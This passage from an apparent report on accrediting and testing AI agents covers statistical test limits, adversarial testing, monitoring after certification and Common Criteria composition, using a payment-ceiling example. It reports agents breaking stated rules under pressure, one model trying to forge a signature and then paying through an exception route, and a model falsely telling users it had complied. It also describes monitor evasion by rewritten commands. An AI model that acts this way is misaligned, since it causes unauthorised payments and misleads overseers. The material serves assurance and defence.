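Accreditation bodies check one another through peer assessment, in which representatives of several bodies examine another member of their group or a candidate for membership. Those that pass can join a mutual recognition arrangement, under which they accept one another's accreditations as equivalent. A British buyer could then rely on a laboratory accredited in Singapore without asking UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, to assess it too.

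Until the end of 2025, two organisations ran the worldwide recognition arrangements. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) dealt mainly with laboratories, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) with certifiers. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over from both on 1 January 2026 (Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, 2026). It has called itself Global ACI since April and brings together accreditation bodies and other interested parties from 142 countries, according to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*. One recognition arrangement has replaced the previous two. Regional groups, such as the Asia-Pacific group described in APAC's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaces IAF and ILAC*, continue under the new arrangement.

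Buyers will still see the old ILAC and IAF marks for a while. Singapore's accreditation body, SAC, has told its clients that their current accreditations remain valid and that they can use these marks until the new one fully replaces them.

The chain of checks therefore ends with a group whose members assess one another. They share an interest in the reputation of accreditation, which gives them a reason to expel a careless member but also a reason to avoid a scandal. A more practical limitation for AI agents is that mutual recognition only commits two countries to accept each other's judgement of which laboratories are competent. Those laboratories may still test the invoice agent differently.

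### Who can take the assessor's licence away

People use "accredited", "notified" and "approved" loosely for any assessor with official-looking credentials. One way to tell the three terms apart is to ask who could withdraw the credential and what the assessor couldn't do without it.

Under ISO/IEC 17011, an accreditation body makes its own accreditation decisions, and they cannot require anyone else's approval. The developer of the invoice agent therefore cannot stop the body from withdrawing accreditation from a laboratory the developer likes, though the laboratory can appeal. But accreditation is often voluntary, so a laboratory that loses it can usually keep testing payment gates and selling reports, as long as it stops claiming to be accredited.

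A notified body's status is closer to a licence, because EU law requires its certificate for certain products. Under the AI Act, an assessor applies to an authority in its own country for appointment and can submit an accreditation certificate as evidence of competence. The European Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object, or two months if the assessor relies on other evidence. The national authority can later suspend or withdraw the appointment. If the Commission finds that a notified body no longer qualifies and the country fails to act, the Commission can withdraw the appointment itself. The assessor could then no longer issue the certificates that the Act requires, even if it kept its accreditation.

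A scheme owner's approval depends on a contract. AIUC, the insurance startup behind AIUC-1, approves the firms that audit against its standard and can stop accepting their audits. This approval is not accreditation under ISO/IEC 17011, because AIUC also runs tests and issues certificates, and the standard forbids an accreditation body to do either. The contractual basis alone does not necessarily make it wrong to call the firms "accredited". The 2020 edition of ISO/IEC 17000 allows an accreditation body's authority to come from contracts, market acceptance or scheme owners, although under the narrower note to the definition in ISO/IEC 17011, it generally comes from government.

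As the scheme owner, AIUC knows its own standard better than a national accreditation body would, and can replace a poor auditor without waiting for the next annual visit. But it could also drop an auditor for being too strict with a customer whose insurance premium it wants. A buyer has more protection if an independent accreditation body also supervises the auditor for the same work.

In Ireland, the national accreditation body, INAB, accredits data protection certifiers under ISO/IEC 17065, and the data protection regulator adds its own requirements. A similar division might suit AI agents, with a specialist body specifying what a competent tester of agents has to know and the accreditation body checking that testers know it.

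Those who rely on an assessor's certificates can sometimes put it out of business by refusing to accept them. Browser makers did this in 2011 to DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified the identity of websites. A large bank could do something similar by refusing payment orders from agents whose certifier it no longer trusted.

### Competence without an agreed method

An accreditation body can check that a laboratory follows its procedure, but somebody has to know what a good procedure is. Good procedures for testing an enforced ceiling are mostly settled, because security laboratories have long experience of attacking access controls.

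*Assured Autonomy*, a 2020 report, found it unclear how even to establish the specifications against which autonomous systems should be certified. It is now possible to write a precise claim about a payment ceiling, but if the ceiling exists only in the model's instructions, there is no agreement on how many forged invoices to test it with, who should write them or how long the tester should keep trying.

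Suppose two laboratories test the same agent. The first uses 1,000 forged invoices from a public collection, which the developer may have used to train the model, and obtains one forbidden payment, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent. The second has skilled attackers write 50 new forgeries and revise each one whenever the agent refuses it. They obtain 20 forbidden payments, a failure rate of 40 per cent. A developer free to choose would hire the first laboratory, and an accreditation body might find nothing wrong with either, because both followed their written procedures, used trained staff and kept good records.

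The accreditation body can reject a procedure, and ISO/IEC 17011 requires it to have a way of determining whether a scheme is suitable for accreditation. Refusing to accredit anyone for testing behavioural bounds would leave buyers with no help in choosing a laboratory, but accepting an immature test would make that test look more reliable than it is.

Accreditation has some value even without a settled method, because it can confirm that the laboratory tested the version named in its report and kept every result, without letting the developer delete the bad ones. Honest record-keeping alone would have been a large improvement in Gujarat. But a buyer of the invoice agent also needs to know whether the laboratory, even if honest, used a test that could have found the problem.

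### Building a method with reference agents

Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory may develop its own method instead of using a published standard one if it validates the method, which means showing that it is fit for its purpose. Two accepted ways to validate a method are to test reference items with known properties and to compare results with other laboratories. Chemists compare results by sending portions of the same sample to many laboratories, and an organiser could do the same with copies of an AI agent.

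To test whether laboratories measure failure rates correctly, the organiser could freeze one version of the invoice agent, with its ceiling only in the instructions, and run it on 100,000 invoices from a fixed pool. Suppose it makes forbidden payments on 2 per cent of them. Each laboratory receives an identical copy, draws 1,000 invoices at random from the same pool and reports its own rate without knowing the organiser's. Chance alone would make the laboratories' results vary, with a standard deviation of

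σ = √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0044

or 0.44 percentage points. The organiser can express each laboratory's error as a z-score, where x is the laboratory's rate and X is the reference rate:

z = (x − X) / σ

A laboratory that finds 23 forbidden payments, or 2.3 per cent, has a z-score of about 0.7, which is unremarkable. One that finds only four has a z-score of about −3.6. Laboratories conventionally treat a score beyond 3 in either direction as a reason to investigate. The second laboratory might discover that it had counted only single orders above €5,000 and missed every invoice that the agent paid in two halves.

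A second exercise could test whether laboratories can find faults. The organiser would give each laboratory a payment gate with ten planted weaknesses. The gate might treat "INV-104" and "INV 104" as different invoices and start a new running total, or accept an approval given for another payee. If one laboratory finds nine weaknesses and another finds three, their customers ought to know. The organiser could also study how the better laboratory worked. After several rounds, laboratories could write down the practices associated with good results, and accreditation bodies could name the resulting method in a scope of accreditation.

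ISO/IEC 17011 already provides for such comparisons. It lists performance in them among the techniques an accreditation body can use, and it treats organising them as an activity for which a body can itself be accredited. It also allows a "flexible" scope, under which a laboratory can change its methods within the competence that the accreditation body has confirmed. This would help laboratories that test agents, because they could add a new type of forged invoice without reapplying.

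Comparisons between laboratories can miss errors that the laboratories share. If ten laboratories use the same collection of forgeries, all ten may be wrong about how an agent handles an attacker who writes new ones. A laboratory that is good at finding planted faults may also be poor at finding unplanned ones. The organiser would need new reference agents for each round, because laboratories would learn the old ones and a model from 2026 may fail in different ways from its successor. A good score is better evidence of competence than a well-kept procedure manual, but it does not prove that the laboratory will find the next agent's faults.

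### What governments have chosen

In its September 2025 roadmap, the British government left the accreditation of firms that assess AI for later, since accreditation depends on settled standards. It planned to begin with a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for people who assess AI, and an £11 million fund for new assessment techniques. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, but third-party assessors made up a relatively small part of it.

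That order makes sense because there is little agreement on how to test agents, but in the meantime buyers have no official way to tell good assessors from bad ones. The government that published the roadmap left office in 2026, so its successor may choose differently.

The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a business district with its own data protection law, issued rules on autonomous systems that process personal data, known as Regulation 10, in September 2023. A year later, its data protection commissioner published a framework for accrediting certifiers and for certifying systems used in high-risk processing, according to Waystone's *Regulatory Update Middle East, September 2024* (2024). In the Global Privacy Assembly's *B3. Dubai International Financial Centre* (2024), DIFC says an advisory committee of experts helped establish the process.

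In Dubai, the certificate covers the system itself, so it is more specific than one for a company's management. According to Mayer Brown's *AI regulation in the DIFC*, the rules also require systems that can generate their own purposes for processing data to stay within principles that people have set. But the framework concerns personal data. It might cover what the invoice agent does with suppliers' names and bank details if that counted as high-risk processing, but it would not cover the €5,000 ceiling.

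The commissioner, not a separate national accreditation body, accredits the certifiers. Controlling both the rules and the choice of assessors should make it easier for the commissioner to act against a bad one. In November 2025, however, White Label Consultancy was the only external accredited certifier, according to Pinsent Masons' *A closer look at Regulation 10 (including certification requirements)* (2025). A regulator will hesitate to remove its only outside certifier, and cannot compare that certifier's results with anyone else's.

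In a consultation that closed on 18 July 2026, DIFC proposed a new Regulation 11, which would let the commissioner recognise outside accreditation and certification frameworks. Hadef & Partners, in *AI and data privacy*, expects this to spare some firms a second certification. It could also bring in more assessors, depending largely on what the commissioner accepts as equivalent. On 17 November DIFC announced its own certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the first for a financial centre, according to Emirates 24|7's *DIFC becomes first financial centre to achieve ISO/IEC 42001:2023 for AI governance* (2026). If the commissioner accepted certificates of that kind in place of a system certificate, a firm could satisfy the rule without anyone having tested its agent.

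Dubai's commissioner has a say over who may certify, but public bodies that evaluate AI often have much less power. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found that governments had given almost none of the evaluation bodies in the sample the power to act on their findings. Such a body could discover that an agent exceeds its payment ceiling but be unable to revoke the agent's certificate or the licence of the assessor who passed it.

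## How much testing can show, and for how long it holds

Even an accredited, independent assessor can run too few tests. The developer of the invoice-paying agent claims, with 95 per cent confidence, that the agent makes a forbidden payment on fewer than one in 10,000 invoices. An assessor can calculate how many invoices it has to run to support that claim.

### How many clean invoices are enough

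Suppose the agent makes a forbidden payment on a fraction p of invoices, and one invoice has no influence on the next. The agent then gets through a single invoice without a violation with probability 1 − p, and through n invoices with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor wants an agent with a failure rate of p or worse to pass no more than one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives the number of trials:

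n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand takes 2,995 trials without a violation. This number is ln(0.05) divided by ln(0.999), or −2.9957 divided by −0.0010005, rounded up. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, dividing three by the failure rate gives nearly the same answer, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

An assessor who allows one violation needs more trials, because a bad agent can now pass by making either no forbidden payment or exactly one:

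(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

| Failure rate to exclude | Trials, no violation | Trials, one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

The middle row applies to the invoice agent, so the test requires 29,956 invoices. At 2,000 invoices a month, that would take 15 months, but the claim is valid for only six months. The assessor therefore has to produce artificial invoices and simulate the bank. If the agent takes a minute per invoice, one copy would finish the test in three weeks and 100 copies would finish it in five hours. Excluding a failure rate of one in a million would take the same 100 copies three weeks.

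The formula also works backwards. A trial of 4,000 invoices without a violation sounds impressive, but it excludes only failure rates above about one in 1,300. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, apply the same reasoning to the common habit of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals. Ten successes cannot exclude a failure rate as high as 25.9 per cent. If a person checked each action before it took effect, the ten successes may also say more about that person than about the agent. (Taneja and Weber work for a company that makes a gate for agents.)

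The assessor has to set the number of permitted violations before testing starts. Suppose the plan required 29,956 invoices without an overpayment, but the agent overpays once and the assessor extends the test to 47,400 invoices with one overpayment allowed. An agent that overpays on one invoice in 10,000 now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5 to about 7.6 per cent.

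More often, the developer will repair the fault and ask to continue. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that nobody can put a limit on how much worse it might make the program. They think testing can give confidence in a repair only if the repaired program runs for a long time without failure. The agent's test period would therefore have to restart after each repair, with no credit for earlier running time.

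### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation holds only if the trials are independent, the test invoices are drawn in the same way as real ones, and the system does not change. Each of these conditions can fail when the system is an agent.

An assessor who needs 30,000 invoices will probably generate them from templates. If 500 templates supply 60 invoices each, and the model treats all invoices from one template alike, the assessor has in effect run only 500 trials. A test with no failures then rules out only failure rates above 0.6 per cent. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports similar clustering of errors in models that solved maths problems with varying names and numbers. Changing the names made little difference, but the errors were concentrated at a few values of certain numbers. Trials are also not independent if the agent has memory, because an invoice it accepted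 in March may affect how it treats the same supplier in April.

The test invoices also have to resemble the buyer's. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. A developer can exploit this by filling the test with €40 stationery bills, which count as trials although the agent is unlikely to break a €5,000 ceiling on them. The test may also include too few forgeries. If they make up 1 per cent of the test invoices, a run of 30,000 without a failure includes only 300 forgeries, and the agent could still fail on 1 per cent of the forgeries it meets in use.

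The third condition fails whenever somebody updates the agent, and the buyer may not find out. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), a proposed rating scheme for single releases of an agent, lists silent changes by the model's provider among the new types of failure that agents bring.

The assessor also has to recognise a violation when it happens. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a well-known customer-service benchmark because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Finally, models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

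### Very low failure rates

Engineers faced these limits long before AI agents existed. Authorities wanted critical aircraft systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, and two 1993 papers argued that testing could not show this for complex software.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from the same model as the calculation above. A program that receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p will fail within t hours with probability

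P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ

If the probability of failure must be no more than one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, the mean time to failure has to be about ten billion hours. Running one copy until it fails once would take around 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the test would still take 114 years, and a single failure is too little data for a firm estimate.

They also considered two ways around the problem. One is to find and repair faults, then extrapolate from the improvement. In one program they examined, finding the last fault that had to be removed would have taken about 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. This works in theory if the versions fail independently, but when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than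 independence would predict. A developer who adds a second AI model to check the first should expect a similar problem, particularly if both models were trained on much of the same text.

Littlewood and Strigini reached their conclusion by a different route. They asked what someone with no prior opinion of a program should believe after watching it run for a time t₀ without failure. The probability that it will run for a further time t is

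R = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, R is one half, so after 30,000 clean invoices such a person should give even odds that the next 30,000 will also be clean. Long debugging improves reliability only slowly. In the test records of a command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures only 3.7 times longer, because the frequent faults show up first and each later repair helps less.

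In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back after 20 years and deny that they had set a fixed numerical limit. They note that cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so more of the remaining doubt concerned the test equipment and the means of judging the results. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

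The invoice agent is fairly easy to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a month would need only 16 days of testing, even for their extreme target, if testers could run each input in a tenth of a second. They set this example aside because a flight control system receives ten or more inputs every second. The invoice agent receives about three an hour, and its claim is much more modest than their target. An assessor can therefore test a claim of one failure in 10,000 on ordinary invoices, and perhaps one in a million with enough money, if the artificial invoices are good enough.

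### What the design can contribute

Both papers allow for evidence other than test results. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety-critical functions into separate, simple subsystems, which are easier to analyse than the whole system. *Design for Validation*, a paper on aircraft electronics, advises engineers to avoid designs whose reliability depends on quantities they can't determine accurately.

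The payment gate follows this advice, because the ceiling no longer depends on how often the model accepts future forgeries. Once an assessor has reviewed the gate's code, tests only need to cover cases the code might not handle, such as an amount in another currency or two orders arriving at the same time. A few hundred well-chosen tests may be more useful here than 30,000 ordinary invoices, since 30,000 orders for €200 would all run the same few lines of code.

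But the reasoning holds only if its assumptions do. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to account for them by estimating the probability that an assumption is true and counting every case where it is false as a failure. Suppose one firm in fifty gives the agent a second bank credential that bypasses the gate. Then the assessor cannot be more than 98 per cent confident that the ceiling holds at a firm picked at random, even if the gate's code is perfect. Once the gate is sound, checking the firm's bank credentials raises that confidence more than further tests of the gate.

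### An attacker chooses the invoices

Average-case testing measures the failure rate on invoices drawn at random from a collection. If one forgery in 10,000 fools the agent, such a test will probably miss it, but a fraudster who finds it can use it every week.

Repeated attempts also help the attacker. If a model with no gate behind it refuses a certain forgery 99 times in 100, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95 per cent after 299 emails. An assessor would need the same number of trials, all clean, to exclude a failure rate of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) derives this formula for repeated attacks on agents and notes that it does not apply to a deterministic guardrail, which blocks the same attack on every retry. The payment gate is such a guardrail.

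An enforced bound can still look better in ordinary use than it does under attack. Taneja and Weber let an agent follow the documentation of 53 add-on packages that called for forbidden actions. The agent attempted such an action in 23 cases, and their gate stopped all 23. They then rewrote dangerous commands without changing their effect. Across eight rewriting techniques, the gate recognised an average of only 52 per cent of the new versions, and it missed every one that downloaded a program in one command and ran it in another. Payments are easier to check, because a payment order has its amount in a fixed field, whereas a harmful command can be written in endless ways.

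In adversarial testing, skilled people try to make the agent fail and adjust their attacks according to how it responds. The result is better stated as the testers' effort than as a failure rate. "Three testers with full access to the instructions spent ten days and obtained no forbidden payment" gives the buyer some idea of how hard an attack would be. A failure rate from the same ten days would mostly depend on which forgeries the testers happened to try.

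Even an excellent adversarial test ends on a certain date. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an attacker who can already interfere with the agent but waits until it has its certificate. Suppose such an attacker can interfere with H tasks afterwards. If interference raises the failure rate from p to v, and sound agents receive a certificate with probability at least 1 − γ, the attacker can cause an expected number of extra failures of at least

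H (v − p)(1 − γ)

If there are 100 tampered invoices, the failure rate rises from almost nothing to 20 per cent, and 95 per cent of sound agents receive certificates, the formula gives 19 forbidden payments (100 × 0.20 × 0.95). A longer test before certification would not lower this figure, because the formula does not include the number of trials. In a randomised experiment with simulated banking tasks and an older model, GPT-4.1 mini, Singh measured 1.98 extra violations for every four tasks after certification.

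### How often agents break stated limits

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent measurements. The researchers built seven simulated organisations with staff directories, documents, chat and work tools, and wrote 97 scenarios in which an agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule. In one version of each scenario, the user stated the rule in the request, and in another, the rule was in an internal document that the task pointed to. Twelve open models worked through all of them, and a program checked whether the agent had changed something it was supposed to leave alone.

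Lee and colleagues also ran each task with and without pressure to finish. Under pressure, the agent received instructions to see the task through, and an automatic reminder each time it stopped early. The average violation rates were:

| Where the agent met the rule | No pressure | Pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

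The averages cover large differences between models. When the rule was in a document and the agent was under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1.0 per cent of tasks and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7 per cent. The agents had rarely overlooked the rule, since in 89 per cent of a sample of these violations the agent had written it down before breaking it.

One task closely resembles the invoice example. A research grant needed two signatures and had one. The model, Gemma 4 12B, tried to sign under an authorised person's name, and the tool rejected the attempt. The model then stopped, but after a second reminder it paid through an exception meant for payments that the bank had returned. When the same rule was in the user's request, the same model followed it through six reminders. An assessor should therefore check whether a payment gate has emergency overrides that the agent can use, because the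 ceiling would then depend on the model's behaviour again.

These rates do not predict how a purchased agent will behave. Every scenario forced a choice between the task and the rule, each model attempted each task only once under each condition, and the study included no proprietary models. GLM 5.3 committed two violations in 194 tasks, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3 per cent on such tasks. The same caution applies to *ScopeBench* (2026), which gave agents security-testing tasks that they could complete only by leaving the permitted area. Agents left it in 13 to 66 per cent of runs, depending on the model, and the paper treats these rates as an upper limit for tasks that can be completed without leaving it.

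*EAIR* (2026) tested groups of agents that handled customer contacts under a quarterly spending cap of $40. Each agent could approve up to $20 on its own. The group exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of those it made several payments that were each permitted. A running total, like the one in the payment gate, would have prevented this.

Compliance can also collapse suddenly under pressure. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) put eight models in simulated economies and tightened their financial targets in steps. Seven went from full compliance to violation rates of 90 to 100 per cent in a single step, so a test that stopped one step earlier would have shown no violations by those models.

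Rabanser and colleagues measured how consistent agents are. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. If p̂ is the share of successful runs on a task, they score its consistency as

C = (2p̂ − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 for consistency, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low across all the models, even though the researchers had removed deliberate randomness wherever the settings allowed. The newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

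### What a change does to the evidence

The 29,956 clean invoices are a sample of the behaviour of one agent, with model build 0914 and instruction file 12. If the developer installs a new build, the assessor has no sample of the new agent's behaviour. The old result may still be a reasonable guide, but its 95 per cent confidence level does not apply to the new agent.

Changes that a developer might describe as routine maintenance can greatly affect whether an agent stays within bounds. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, half of the violations that appeared only under pressure came before any reminder, when the only difference was a few sentences in the agent's instructions. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) compared ways for agents to store notes on earlier work. In finance tasks under pressure, the rate of unauthorised actions was 7.1 per cent with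 free-text notes written in one go and 53.3 per cent with structured notes built up step by step.

New tools and permissions can undermine enforced bounds too, if they give the agent a route to the bank that avoids the gate.

### Four ways to handle change

The simplest remedy is to retest at fixed intervals, as happens every quarter under AIUC-1. An age limit on evidence works similarly. Smart card evaluators, for example, usually allow 18 months when they reuse an earlier evaluation. Retesting can catch changes that nobody reported, but it may catch them months late. Small retests also find only large changes. An assessor who runs 300 invoices each quarter will usually notice if the failure rate has risen to one in 100, but probably not if it has risen from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000.

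The EU AI Act instead ties reassessment to changes in the system. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the Act's requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. If the provider applies this rule honestly, it triggers reassessment sooner than a fixed schedule would. However, the provider of a recruitment agent can hardly judge whether a new model build affects compliance without running the tests again. For systems that keep learning after sale, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented.

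The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers plan for changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the procedure for developing and testing each one, and the expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the procedure.

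A plan for the invoice agent might allow a new model build if it handles 29,956 fresh invoices without a violation and withstands ten days of attack by outside testers. This would let the developer update the model every month without a new certificate. It also creates a temptation. A build that fails on exactly one invoice in 10,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing the invoice test, so a developer that tries 14 such builds has about an even chance that at least one will pass:

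1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

The plan should therefore require the developer to report every attempt, and the assessor should keep the test invoices secret and replace them each time.

The fourth remedy is to keep monitoring the agent and suspend the certificate when something goes wrong. Only this remedy directly addresses Singh's patient attacker. In Singh's experiments, a monitor that could permanently revoke permission to operate reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 tasks, even though the attacker could see how the monitor worked. The agents also completed fewer tasks, because revocation stops useful work as well as harmful work.

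Monitoring needs a more reliable source of data than the agent's own reports. In 12 of 20 rule-breaking runs in Lee and colleagues' sample, Gemma 4 26B told the user that it had complied. The monitor for the invoice agent should compare the bank's records with the approvals. It should also react to single violations, because a monitor that waited for a rising trend would not have detected the sudden collapses in the simulated economies before they happened.

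Suspending the certificate at the first violation is strict but practical. The agent handles 12,000 invoices in six months. In that time, an agent that only just meets the claim would have about a 70 per cent chance of having its certificate suspended, and one ten times better would have about an 11 per cent chance. Each suspension would follow a real unapproved payment above €5,000, which somebody ought to investigate anyway. During the suspension, the gate could require approval for every payment, so the firm could still pay its suppliers.

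### Which changes should end the certificate

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft sponsored by the non-profit MLCommons, proposes attaching a list of invalidating changes to every claim about an agent. It distinguishes changes that void the claim, changes that require a partial retest and changes that have no effect. Changes that void the claim include a new area of use, a more consequential type of action, the removal of a critical control, and a change of model that can alter the tested behaviour. The draft also mentions a stricter alternative, under which a claim lapses after a set number of days unless someone renews it with fresh evidence.

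The example claim lapses when any named part changes. That is sensible if the ceiling exists only in the model's instructions, but too strict if the certificate covers only the payment gate, as in the draft Security Target. The table applies the three categories to both cases.

| Change | Certificate for the payment gate | Certificate for an agent with the ceiling only in its instructions |
|---|---|---|
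| New model build | Continues | Ends, unless a change plan covers it |
| Edited instructions or a new memory system | Continues | Ends, unless a change plan covers it |
| Invoices in a new language after a takeover | Continues | Retest on the new invoices |
| New web browser for the agent | Suspended until the assessor confirms that its traffic goes through the proxy | Ends |
| Second bank credential that bypasses the gate | Ends | Ends |
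| Repair to the gate's code | Ends, unless a change plan covers it | Does not apply |
| Ceiling raised to €50,000 | Ends | Ends |
| Model moved to another hosting company | Ceiling continues; the bound on data is suspended until the new host gives the same undertaking | Retest, because the new host may run the model differently |
| Managers begin to approve everything within seconds | Suspended until approvals are meaningful again | Suspended for the same reason |

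The last row involves no technical change. Hsu and colleagues suggest detecting it by checking the approval log for how long managers take and how often they reject something. They also suggest occasionally inserting a harmless but wrong proposal, which the system blocks before it takes effect, to see whether anyone notices. For the invoice agent, this could be a €6,000 invoice for goods the firm never ordered. If the managers approve it, the gate is still enforcing its rule, but the approvals no longer protect the firm's money.

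## Composite evaluation under the Common Criteria

Re-evaluating the whole invoice agent whenever a supplier changes a part would be expensive. Most security evaluations of IT products cost hundreds of thousands of euros (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024, *Chain of trust*).

Makers of smart cards, such as bank cards and electronic passports, have the same problem. One company designs the chip, another writes the software, and the issuer wants a certificate for the finished card. Common Criteria evaluators therefore have rules for basing one certificate on another.

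### Assurance levels and attack potential

The Common Criteria grade evaluations on a scale of seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. The level shows how thoroughly evaluators examined a product, but says nothing about how strict the product's limits are. A payment gate with a €50,000 ceiling could reach EAL6 while one with a €5,000 ceiling had only EAL2. Each level keeps the work of the level below and adds to it:

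| Level | What the evaluators add | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Tests against the specification; a search for publicly known weaknesses | None named |
| EAL2 | The developer's outline design and test results; their own analysis of possible weaknesses | Basic |
| EAL3 | Fuller test coverage; checks on how the developer protects the product from tampering during development | Basic |
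| EAL4 | A detailed design and the source code of the security functions | Enhanced-Basic |
| EAL5 | A design in semi-formal notation; a well-structured program | Moderate |
| EAL6 | A mathematical model of selected security rules; a simple, layered design | High |
| EAL7 | A mathematical description of the overall design; a repeat of all the developer's tests | High |

The last column gives the attack potential, which is the strength of attacker the product must withstand in the evaluators' tests. It combines factors such as skill, time, equipment and knowledge of the product. Against the payment gate, a basic attacker might try a few published tricks by email, while an attacker with high potential might obtain a copy of the gate and study it for months.

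Vulnerability analysis has its own grades, AVA_VAN 1 to 5, and a developer can choose a higher grade than the product's EAL requires. A buyer worried about skilled attackers should therefore check the AVA_VAN grade as well as the EAL.

EAL4 is probably the highest level that a developer can afford to reach with an existing product. Above it, the developer usually has to design the product for evaluation from the start. EAL7 is practical only for products with a narrow security function that suits mathematical analysis. The payment gate might qualify, because it is a short program that applies one rule. A ceiling in the model's instructions would probably fail at EAL4 or below, because the evaluators would need to see the code that carries out the security function, and nobody can identify the part of a model that enforces the ceiling.

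### Two ways to reuse a certificate

Suppose the payment gate runs on a certified sandbox. The gate's developer could list the sandbox among the assumptions in the gate's Security Target, the document that states what the gate is claimed to protect. The Common Criteria allow this but warn that it gives no formal assurance about how the two parts interact or whether combining them creates new weaknesses.

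Two procedures with confusingly similar names examine a base component together with a dependent component, which runs on the base and relies on it. In a composed evaluation, both components already have their own certificates, and the evaluators examine only the interaction between them. In a composite evaluation, only the base needs a certificate, and the evaluators examine the finished product as a whole, reusing the results of the base's evaluation.

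The 2026 edition of the standard keeps both procedures. ISO/IEC (2026) list no changes to composition in Part 1, and the only requirement they list as added to Part 3 concerns formal models. In Part 5, they now present the composite evaluation package, COMP, as a family with one member, COMP1. Developers who know the 2022 composition rules should therefore find little new in the 2026 edition.

### Composed evaluation: joining two certified parts

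Suppose the payment gate and the firm's login service each have an EAL5 certificate. The gate relies on the login service to identify the employee who approves a payment. A composed evaluation of the two has five families of requirements:

| Family | What the evaluators check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Composition rationale | Both parts have had a suitable evaluation, and the base runs in its certified configuration | The login service still requires a password and a code from a phone |
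| Reliance | The gate's developer has described everything the gate needs from the base | The gate needs the name of the person who is at the approval screen now |
| Development evidence | The base's interfaces meet those needs | The login service keeps a session open for eight hours, so the name may belong to someone who has gone home |
| Interface testing | The interfaces behave as described | Testers log in two employees at once and let sessions expire |
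| Vulnerability analysis | Nobody can exploit a weakness in the combination | Testers try to approve a payment through a session left open on a shared computer |

Both original certificates could be correct here. The gate's evaluators assumed the login was reliable, and the login service's evaluators had no reason to consider payments. The problem appears only when someone compares what the gate requires from the login service with what that service provides.

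The composed assurance packages, CAP-A to CAP-C, set the depth of this work. CAP-A requires no help from the base's developer and sets no level of attacker that the combination must resist. CAP-B adds a description of the main subsystems and requires resistance to Basic attackers. CAP-C, the highest package, extends the description to individual modules and requires resistance to Enhanced-Basic attackers. Two components that each resist attackers with high potential can therefore be rated no higher than Enhanced-Basic in combination.

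The scale stops there because the evaluators don't learn enough about the design to imitate a strong attacker, who may know the product in detail. The development evidence in a composed evaluation lacks that detail because the procedure is meant to spare the base's developer from handing over everything again.

EURO-MILS, a European research project on secure software for aircraft and cars, compared the two procedures for an aircraft's security gateway. Schwarz, Müller and Söding-Freiherr von Blomberg (2015), in *Trustworthy MILS*, found composed evaluation too weak for the most safety-critical aircraft systems and thought EAL5 suited them better. They also warned of a "combinatorial explosion", because every pair of base and dependent components needs its own assessment. An agent with four dependent components that all rely on the same three bases would need twelve assessments.

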